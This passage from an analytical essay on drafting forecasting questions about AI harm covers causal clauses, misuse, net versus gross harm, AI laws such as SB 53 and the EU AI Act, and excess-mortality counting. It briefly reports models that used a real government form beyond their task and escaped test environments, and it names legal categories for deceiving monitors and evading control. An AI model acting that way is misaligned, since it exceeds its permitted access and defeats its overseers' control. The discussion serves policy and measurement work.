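Carlini's clause is also hard to apply to this case, but for a different reason. No legal system treats a chatbot as a person who can be at fault, so legal blame always falls on a human or company. A judge who took "the AI is at fault" literally could therefore never resolve the question yes on legal grounds. The driverless-car example suggests that Carlini means to count harm for which the maker or operator would be liable, rather than the user or a reviewer.

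Whether harm from AI-written code should be attributed to the AI depends mainly on how much weight to give a human's review of the code. Traders on the $1 billion market asked whether the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed millions of computers, would have counted if ChatGPT had written the bug. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted, since nobody blames autocomplete for bugs. That reasoning seems right when the AI suggested a few lines, but it is much less convincing when the AI wrote the whole program and the reviewer only skimmed it.

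The word "approved" covers both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who approves a target every twenty seconds, though the second is closer to a formality. The $1 billion market counts an AI-led strike only if its operators did not intend it, so an officer's approval would probably rule it out. An approval would not rule out the strike under the market on 1,000 deaths, because that market counts specific operational decisions by an AI, such as "safe to proceed", that people follow. One trader in that market bought "yes" shares and linked to a *New York Times* story on AI weapons in Ukraine.

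### The November 2026 outages

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) listed the failures in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. On 11 November Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down around the world, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix the company had begun installing in the summer. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug on 16 November. The next day an internal update took down some of Apple's services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network it uses for classified messages.

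Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", and the government saw no sign that the failures were connected. If these accounts are right, most of the outages would not count under any clause. Many people still suspected AI. Tangermann (2026), in *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*, reported that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that "one guy in the tech industry" had blamed AI. Anyone resolving a question based on "credible reports" would have to decide whether a cabinet secretary's secondhand claim from an unnamed source qualifies.

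The NSA's outage is the one in the table because it is indirectly linked to AI. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and an alert in October led organisations to patch them urgently. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems did not come back up as expected after patching. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

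A judge applying the but-for test could say that without AI the flaws would have stayed hidden and nobody would have been patching that week, while another could say that human researchers would have found them soon enough. The AI's role in the NSA's case is also uncertain. Matishak (2026) reported on the second day of the outage, in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that nobody yet knew whether the vulnerability was "AI-derived or human-driven". Under the remaining clauses the answer is no either way, because the AI worked as intended and people decided what to patch and when.

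### Whether misuse should count

The argument for excluding misuse is that it isolates failures of the AI. Someone who wants to know whether developers can build systems that behave as intended learns little from a count that includes poisonings by people who consulted a chatbot. Such a count would also rise as AI became more popular, even if AI became no more dangerous, because more poisoners would use chatbots to look things up. Failures and crimes also need different remedies, since better training may stop an AI from misreading its instructions but won't change a murderer's intent.

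A question that excludes misuse leaves out harm that people use AI to cause, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know about all the harm it might do. Misuse may also be the more likely route to some disasters. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a yes would most likely come from somebody using AI to create a pandemic, and then asked, "Would that even count?" If traders disagree about the answer, the market's 5% probability averages forecasts of two different events.

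Human misuse and AI failure can also be hard to separate. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so when a model helps a poisoner, its safeguards have failed as well. If an attacker gives an agent a vague goal and the agent picks the victims, it's unclear how much of the harm the attacker intended. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' questions about a million deaths, a panel of experts decides whether the people nominally in control intended the deaths. This makes clear who decides, but the panel may have little evidence of intent after an event that size.

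The best solution is probably to ask two questions with the same threshold and deadline, one that counts any harm from AI and one that excludes misuse. A single question that leaves misuse undefined can't provide either probability. If forecasters give 30% to the broad question and 12% to the narrow one, the difference of 18 percentage points is the chance that misuse reaches the threshold and an AI failure does not. The chance that misuse reaches it at all would be higher, because both could happen.

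### Net and gross harm

Gross harm is the harm AI causes. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm AI prevents, or equivalently, total harm with AI minus total harm without it. The imaginary driverless fleet from the discussion of running totals killed 800 people a year where human drivers would have killed 4,000, so its gross harm was 800 deaths a year and its net harm was minus 3,200.

Most questions count gross harm, although few say so. Carlini's question and Manifold's market on 1,000 deaths both count the deaths a self-driving fleet causes without subtracting the lives it saves. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so even self-driving cars a thousand times safer than human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths in ten months if they did all the driving.

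Gross harm is much easier to settle, because each crash has a victim and usually a police report, while lives saved have to be estimated statistically. It also fits how courts treat individual victims, since a company can't defend itself against a lawsuit over one death by showing that its cars saved other people. But gross harm is a bad guide to whether a government should allow the cars, and a headline about AI passing 1,000 deaths could easily turn people against a technology that was saving lives. Net harm can mislead in the other direction by hiding preventable deaths. If a hospital's AI saves 10,000 patients and kills 1,000 through one fixable error, a net count would record only 9,000 lives saved.

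A compromise is to compare the AI with a competent human in each incident and count only the harm the human would have avoided. If careful drivers would have avoided 300 of the fleet's 800 deaths, the count is 300. Manifold's $1 billion market comes close to this because its but-for test applies to every incident. A military strike counts only if it would not have happened under manual direction, and a crash by an AI pilot probably wouldn't count if any human pilot would have crashed too.

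The NSA's outage shows how hard it can be to calculate net harm. The lost working days are gross harm, and someone could estimate their cost from staff records. But the patches may also have kept intruders out of the agency's systems, so calculating the net harm would require estimating how many break-ins they prevented and how bad each would have been.

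## Legal definitions of serious AI harm as templates

Legislators face many of the same drafting problems as question writers. Several recent laws define serious harm from AI so that companies know what they must plan for or report. The definitions include a threshold, a causal clause and exclusions. A question writer can borrow one of them, but wording written for regulation may not work in a forecasting question.

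### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

California's first attempt at a law on serious AI harm was SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against "critical harm". In the drafts collected by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, the test was whether a model could "cause or materially enable" such harm. "Materially enable" is broader than "cause" and would cover a model that a terrorist used to learn how to make a weapon.

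The final bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- the same toll from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
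- other grave harms of comparable severity.

It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. It would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. California's later law did not keep that deadline, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted.

The bill's definition of "critical harm" would make a poor template. It sets no number for "mass casualties", so a forecaster couldn't tell whether 20 deaths would be enough, and "other grave harms" leaves much to the judgment of whoever resolves the question.

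### SB 53, clause by clause

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The law has two linked definitions. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risks", which might happen, and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which have already happened.

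The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out both definitions shortly before the final vote. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model must also do one of the following:

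- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a hospital's AI miscalculates doses and kills 200 patients. The deaths probably wouldn't count under SB 53's definition, because the AI neither helped anyone make a weapon nor evaded anyone's control, and a human who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. They might have counted under SB 1047, which included crimes of gross negligence. LEAP's forecasters thought errors in critical infrastructure were among the most likely ways for AI to kill 50 people, so a question that borrowed SB 53's definition would exclude much of what they had in mind.

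The list also covers some kinds of misuse but not others. An attack counts if a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help, but not if a hacker closely supervises a model while it shuts down a power grid, because that model has human oversight.

SB 53's four exclusions are risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and falls in the value of shares. The last exclusion would have settled the dispute over whether a chatbot answer that erased $100 billion in shareholder value counted in Manifold's $100 million market.

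Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. The most serious is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, a company could argue that a disaster nobody foresaw does not qualify. It is also unclear whether the harm has to reach the threshold. If a plot to spread a virus kills 12 people when it could easily have killed thousands, there was a catastrophic risk, but whether that risk "materialized" is debatable.

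Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. One injury is enough, a far lower threshold than 50 people, but a model that escaped and spent a month inside a bank's computers would not count on this ground unless someone was injured or killed.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can count without causing harm. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An outsider would rarely have the evidence to judge this.

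SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time in a chapter that protects whistleblowers. Under that definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, stolen weights also count if the theft leads to damage to or loss of property. A question about "a critical safety incident as defined in SB 53" could therefore refer to either definition.

### From 100 people to 50

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had also analysed an earlier draft, in July. The wording changed considerably in two months.

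| | July 2025 draft | September 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts the attack or assists in it | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
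| Stolen weights | Always count | Count only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Must cause death, injury or financial damage | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| Deception outside tests | Always counts | Counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Every change except the lower toll made the definitions narrower. The committee listed several of them among amendments meant to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after tech industry lobbying. This opposition doesn't explain why the toll fell from 100 people to 50, which made the law stricter, and the committee gave no reason. One guess is that supporters won the lower figure in exchange for narrower wording elsewhere.

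The committee's summary described the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", but the definition also counts serious injuries. A question based on the summary would exclude attacks like the one on the Tokyo subway, which the law could cover.

Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" matters most for crimes whose harm builds up over time. If an AI agent ran a scam that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, the $2 billion loss would clearly come from a scheme, but probably not from a single incident.

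### New York and Illinois

When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, its definition of critical harm required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its causal clause was unusually careful. Harm inflicted by a human counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the human's act was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Under this test, a decorator who left a client's house unlocked would be responsible for the theft that followed, and a man who supplied heroin would probably be responsible for the user's death.

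Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments replaced these definitions with ones close to SB 53's, including the threshold of more than 50 people, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as modelled largely on the other two. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard. A forecaster who understands SB 53's definitions can therefore read the other two laws fairly easily, though the reporting deadlines differ.

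### "Serious incident" in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act is much broader. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

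The definition sets no minimum toll, so one death is enough. Because it covers harm caused "indirectly", it also includes many cases that the clauses in forecasting questions would exclude. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Under Carlini's clause, the doctor might be at fault instead of the AI.

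The threshold is so low that a serious incident will almost certainly happen by 2028, so there is little point in asking whether one will. Asking how many will happen is more useful, though the count would depend heavily on how diligently companies report them. Breaches of fundamental rights would be the hardest to count, because courts can take years to decide whether one occurred.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for these reports and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another computer. A breach that hurt nobody could therefore require a report to the EU but not to California.

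| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Department of Financial Services |
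| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| EU code, general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office |

New York counts its deadline from a company's own determination, which gives the company some control over when the period starts. California counts from discovery, and business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 lets developers correct their reports later, so a question that resolves on the first report could resolve based on a mistake.

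### What a borrowed definition gets you

The text of a law is public and fairly stable, and lawyers have usually argued over it before a forecaster sees it. A law may also require an official to apply it. In California, for instance, the Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident that a frontier developer reports.

That duty is of limited use for resolving questions. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. The reports are confidential, and the office's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. A public ruling on a particular incident would probably come only if the attorney general sued a developer for failing to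 report it.

The injury requirements are a bigger problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them. The applications did no known harm and the model apparently did not deceive its developer, so the episode would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, though Anthropic still reported it to the federal government.

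Newsom's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A question based on SB 53 could resolve "no" despite all of these incidents. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

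SB 53 also covers only some developers and models. The committee's analysis mentions a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery AI to reward toxicity, and the AI generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. Because that AI was a specialised system, an attack using one of its molecules would fall outside SB 53 however many people it killed. An attack using a general-purpose model would also fall outside the law if the model was trained with slightly less computing power than the law's threshold.

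These limits are easier to defend in a disclosure law than in a forecasting question. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A legislature might reasonably exempt small companies from the paperwork, but someone forecasting deaths from AI has no reason to exclude those caused by small companies' models.

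### A definition rewritten as a question

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could become the following question.

**Will an AI model contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs owners more than $1 billion in property, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029?**

The question resolves yes if all of these conditions hold:

1. The incident begins between those dates. Acts that carry out a single plan count as one incident, and harm counts if it occurs within 365 days of the start.
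2. More than 50 people die or spend at least one night in hospital because of the incident, or owners lose property worth more than $1 billion in 2026 dollars through damage, destruction or theft. Lost sales and falls in share prices do not count.
3. An AI model from any developer did at least one of the following:
   - helped someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, in a way that published sources could not have
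   - caused death or injury, or carried out a cyberattack, extortion or theft, without a human approving that particular act
   - kept operating after its operator tried to stop it.
4. Without the model's part in it, the incident would probably have stayed below both thresholds.
5. By 31 December 2031, an official investigation, a court or the model's developer has published an account that supports conditions 3 and 4. Three judges, named when the question opens, decide by majority whether all five conditions are more likely than not to hold. If nobody has published such an account by then, the question resolves no.

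The most important change to the legal definition is that the forecasting question covers an event instead of a risk. A forecaster can't check whether a risk was "foreseeable and material", and keeping those words might exclude disasters that nobody foresaw. The question also drops the limits on developers and computing power because they would exclude harm for reasons unrelated to its severity. It drops the exclusion for lawful federal activity because an outsider may never learn whether a secret operation was lawful.

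The phrase "a single plan" restores some of the July draft's wording, so the year-long scam would count. A night in hospital is a crude measure of serious injury, but hospitals record it. Stating the threshold in 2026 dollars prevents inflation from lowering it in real terms.

The question no longer mentions murder or assault because both depend on a state of mind, and resolving a forecast should not require establishing what an AI intended. This change makes the question considerably broader, so the hospital AI that miscalculated doses would now count if a human did not approve each dose. A writer who wants to stay closer to SB 53 could require evidence that the model was pursuing the harm, but this would lead to more arguments about resolution.

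Condition 4 replaces "materially contribute" with a but-for test. This test is stricter, and an incident would fail it if the AI and a human gang each did enough damage on their own, but it gives the judges a definite comparison. The two extra years allow for slow investigations. Even under SB 53, a developer that discovered an incident on 20 December would have until 4 January to report it.

The rewritten question is less useful for predicting what the law will require, so a company that wants to know how often it will have to file reports should use the legal definition unchanged. Another possible question is whether the state's annual summary will include any critical safety incidents, though a "no" might mean only that developers had decided their incidents didn't qualify.

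### When the law changes

A question that uses the phrase "as defined in SB 53" could change in meaning while people are forecasting it. Between July and September 2025, the bill's casualty threshold was halved and its rules on stolen weights became much stricter.

California may well amend the law again soon. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They include mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor. They would also expand incident reporting, although the governor's announcement did not specify which additional incidents developers would have to report.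 Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*).

Suppose there is a 70% chance that California extends its reporting requirement to escapes that injure nobody, and that the chance of a reportable incident next year is 60% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The forecast for a question that follows the law as it changes should then be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The forecast would fall to 10% if legislators rejected the change, even though AI had become no safer.

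Which companies the law covers could also change. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's technology department to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Illinois will also publish yearly recommendations for updating its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

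Question writers usually deal with possible amendments by copying the legal definition into the question and dating it, as in "SB 53 as it stood on 5 December 2026", so that forecasters know what they are predicting. But once the law is amended, officials will apply the new definition, and the question's judges will have to apply the old one without the officials' help.

Federal rules could also make questions about state incident reports misleading. California and Illinois can both accept equivalent federal requirements in place of their own. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. If that process became a legal requirement that the states accepted, developers might report to the federal government instead, and a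 question about reports to California could resolve no even if there were more incidents that year than ever before.

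## Counting deaths when no one can name the victims

Anyone who writes a question about 50 deaths assumes that somebody can count them. That is easy if an AI error brings down an airliner, because the airline has a list of passengers. If an AI error cuts off a region's electricity for a week in January, some people will die of cold and others because a ventilator stops or a dialysis clinic closes. Most of them will be old or ill, and some might have died that week anyway, so nobody will have a complete list of the victims.

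### Case counts and excess deaths

The National Academies' *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020) describes two ways to count the dead. Officials can count case by case, with doctors and medical examiners deciding whether each death was related to the disaster and recording it on the death certificate. Or statisticians can estimate excess deaths:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

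Expected deaths are those that would have happened without the disaster. If statisticians expected 100 deaths and 140 people died, the excess is 40, but nobody can say which 40 of the 140 people would otherwise have lived.

Case counts tend to be too low because they include only deaths that a doctor connected to the disaster. If someone dies because their insulin spoiled during a blackout, the doctor may record only diabetes as the cause. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some doctors were reluctant to link deaths to the storm because the judgement seemed subjective and they worried about liability, according to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*. Doctors would probably find it even harder to link a death to an AI, since they would rarely know that one was involved.

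The difficulty with excess deaths is the expected number, which nobody can observe. The crudest method is to average the same months of earlier years. Acosta and Irizarry (2020), in *A Flexible Statistical Framework for Estimating Excess Mortality*, model the expected deaths on day *t* as

*μ*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) × exp[*α*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) + *w*(*t*)]

where *N* is the population, *α* is the long-term trend in the death rate, *s* is the season and *w* is the day of the week. They fit the model to ordinary periods, project it through the disaster and compare the result with the deaths that occurred.

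Small choices in such a model can change the estimate substantially. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, first put Germany's excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 195,000. They had scaled up the recorded deaths for 2016 to 2018 because they thought the records were incomplete. This created a false dip in 2019, which lowered the expected number of deaths. With unadjusted records and a straight-line trend, the estimate fell to 122,000. A question with a threshold of 150,000 would have changed from yes to no with no new information about deaths.

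Excess deaths measure net harm, because lives saved reduce the observed total. A question writer who wants to count gross harm therefore can't use this method.

### Hurricane Maria

In early December 2017, more than two months after Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico's official death toll was 64. Its forensic institute had to confirm every death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. Agence France-Presse reported in *Hurricane Maria killed 4,600 in Puerto Rico, 70 times official toll* (2018) that the government then stopped publishing its data on hurricane deaths and refused researchers access.

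Deaths can be estimated without a list of victims by surveying households. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, a Harvard-led team (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) went door to door and asked 3,299 randomly chosen households, with 9,522 members, who had died and when. The households reported 38 deaths between the storm and the end of 2017. The team scaled this up to the whole island, compared it with the official death rate for the same months of 2016, and estimated 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 793 to 8,498.

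The interval is so wide because each death in the survey represented about 320 on the island. At the 2016 death rate, the researchers would have heard of about 23 deaths, so the estimate of 4,645 rests on roughly 15 additional deaths in the sample. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left in their households to respond. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

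Puerto Rico's governor commissioned George Washington University to make another estimate from the death registry. Its researchers accounted for the 8% of the population who left the island. Fewer residents means fewer expected deaths, so ignoring the departures would have undercounted the excess. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018.

| Method | Deaths up to | Estimate | 95% interval |
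|---|---|---|---|
| Official case count | December 2017 | 64 | – |
| Comparison with earlier years' monthly deaths | December 2017 | 1,139 | – |
| Kishore and colleagues, household survey | December 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |
| George Washington University, registry model | December 2017 | 2,098 | – |
| George Washington University, registry model | February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

Even the choice of statistical test can greatly change the estimated death toll. Acosta and Irizarry applied a method the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to spot unusual weeks, and it flagged only four consecutive weeks after the storm, with 527 or 796 excess deaths depending on the version. Using their own model, which is designed to detect a smooth rise and fall over many weeks, they estimated more than 3,000.

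Suppose an AI had caused a disaster like this one, and a question asked whether it killed more than 1,000 people "according to official figures". At the end of 2017 the answer would have been no. Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) reported that on 28 August 2018 the governor said he would change the official toll to 2,975 by executive order. The answer therefore became yes eleven months after the storm. A question like this needs a date by which the deaths must occur and a later date by which someone must publish the count. The first date also affects the toll, since extending the period by two months added almost 900 deaths to George Washington University's estimate.

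### When the interval straddles the threshold

A threshold of 3,000 deaths would fall inside George Washington University's interval. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval implies about a 44% chance that the true toll was above 3,000. (Reading a confidence interval as a set of probabilities is a simplification, but it does little damage here.)

The simplest rule is to use the central estimate, so a question with a threshold of 3,000 deaths would resolve no on an estimate of 2,975. This fits the "more likely than not" standard that many questions already use. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above the threshold, but that makes a yes less likely when deaths are hard to measure. The Harvard survey implies about a 97% chance that Maria killed more than 1,000 people, yet a question with that threshold would resolve no under the stricter rule because the survey's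 interval starts at 793. Manifold lets a creator resolve a market at a percentage, so a market with a threshold of 3,000 could resolve at 44%.

None of these rules deals with errors in the model itself. The intervals around Germany's first and second estimates, 161,000 to 229,000 and 101,000 to 143,000, don't overlap. It is safer to specify before the disaster whose estimate will count. If the writer can't predict who will produce one, the median of all published estimates for the same period is a reasonable fallback. For Maria up to December 2017, the median of the three statistical estimates in the table is 2,098.

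### Covid-19

Governments reported 5.42 million Covid-19 deaths to the World Health Organization for 2020 and 2021. Msemburi and colleagues estimated 14.83 million excess deaths, or 2.74 times as many, with an interval from 13.23 to 16.58 million. The difference includes people who had the virus but never took a test, and people who died because the pandemic disrupted their medical care. Anyone writing a question about an engineered pandemic should state whether deaths from disrupted care count.

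Only 100 of the organization's 194 member countries had complete monthly death records for the whole nation. In Africa, only 6 of 47 did. For most of the others, the researchers had to predict the *observed* deaths too, using data such as test results, lockdowns and temperature.

Rival estimates of excess deaths agree fairly well on the total across years but not on individual years. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, gives 5.89 million excess deaths for 2020, while the World Health Organization's figure is 4.47 million. A question with a threshold of five million excess deaths in 2020 would resolve yes under the first estimate and no under the second.

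If somebody used an AI to design a virus that caused a pandemic, these methods could estimate how many people it killed, but judges would still have to decide whether the AI's help satisfied the question's causal clause.

### Chernobyl

Doctors can name few of the people killed by the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. In *Chernobyl at 40 years*, Gale (2026), who helped treat the victims, counts 29 deaths among more than 200 people with high radiation doses, and three from the explosion. Most estimates of the full toll are far higher because they include projected cancer deaths. Researchers project these deaths by estimating the radiation dose each group received and multiplying it by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose, which they take largely from studies of atomic bomb survivors.

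In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths from radiation among the 600,000 most exposed people. About 100,000 of those 600,000 would die of cancer anyway. A cancer caused by radiation looks the same as any other, and no one can confirm from cancer registers a 4% increase over several decades in which smoking, drinking and medical care also changed.

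Thyroid cancer is an exception because it is rare and the thyroid absorbs radioactive iodine. *Cancers after Chornobyl* followed people in contaminated parts of Ukraine and found 450 thyroid cancers between 1990 and 2016, compared with an expected 347.5. It found no excess of solid cancers overall. A hundred extra cases are noticeable among a few hundred thyroid cancers but hard to detect among the 27,000 cancers of all kinds in the same group.

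Suppose an AI running a chemical plant releases a carcinogen that gives each of ten million people a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The projected toll is 1,000 deaths, most of them decades away, in a population where perhaps two million people will die of cancer anyway. A question that counted projected deaths would resolve on a calculation that nobody could check against a register. Most AI harms also have no equivalent of the atomic-bomb studies to provide the necessary risk estimates, such as the risk of suicide per hour spent with a chatbot. For most questions, it is better to exclude projected deaths explicitly.

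### Heatwaves

Researchers can also attribute deaths by comparing the actual world with a modelled one. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe in summer*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026) estimated that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 European cities between June and August 2026. They applied temperature-mortality curves, fitted to data from 2000 to 2019, to the summer's temperatures, without using records of that summer's deaths. They then repeated the calculation with human-caused warming subtracted from the temperatures. The difference was 32,619 deaths, or 65% of the original estimate.

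This is a but-for test applied to a population. About two-thirds of the heat deaths would not have happened without climate change, though nobody can identify which ones. With a threshold of 40,000, a question about deaths from heat would resolve yes, but one about deaths from climate change would resolve no. Similarly, if an AI error could prolong a blackout, the question writer has to say whether all the blackout's deaths would count or only the additional ones.

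The method is quick enough that the paper came out on 14 October, six weeks after the summer ended. However, the curves may be out of date, because people's vulnerability to heat may have changed since 2019.

Several governments published estimates by comparing registered deaths with a baseline from earlier periods. Barnes and colleagues point out that those periods may already include some human-caused warming. Estimates of deaths from AI have the same problem, because if hospitals gradually adopt an AI that kills a few patients every year, those deaths will become part of the baseline and the excess will shrink towards zero.

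### The smallest effect anyone could detect

Even if nothing changes, the number of deaths varies from year to year by chance. When many people each have a small, independent risk of dying, the total follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, *E*. About 95% of counts fall within two standard deviations of *E*, so an excess has to be larger than about 2√*E* to stand out.

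| Deaths | Expected number | Smallest detectable excess | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US deaths in a year | 3,094,593 | 3,518 | 0.1% |
| US suicides in a year | 49,316 | 444 | 0.9% |
| US suicides in a month | 4,110 | 128 | 3% |
| US suicides at ages 10 to 14 in a year | 481 | 44 | 9% |
| One hospital with 100 deaths a month | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The suicide figures are for 2023 and come from *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025). If chatbots caused 400 additional suicides a year, the toll would be four times a threshold of 100 deaths, but nobody could find the effect in the national total.

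In practice the limit is much higher, because risks are not constant or independent. A recession or a pandemic changes many people's risk at once. Acosta and Irizarry therefore added extra variation to their model, and *Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson specification* (2026) warns that ignoring this variation makes forecast intervals too narrow.

The suicide figures show how large this variation can be. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025, bringing the number of annual totals since 2018 to eight. Their standard deviation is about 1,130, five times what chance alone would produce. An effect would therefore have to exceed about 2,300 deaths a year to stand out, or about 1,400 if one leaves out 2020, when suicides fell sharply. A model that explained some of the changes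 could reveal smaller effects, but experts often can't explain them. The Milwaukee Independent reported that experts could not say exactly why there were about 500 fewer suicides in 2024 than in 2023.

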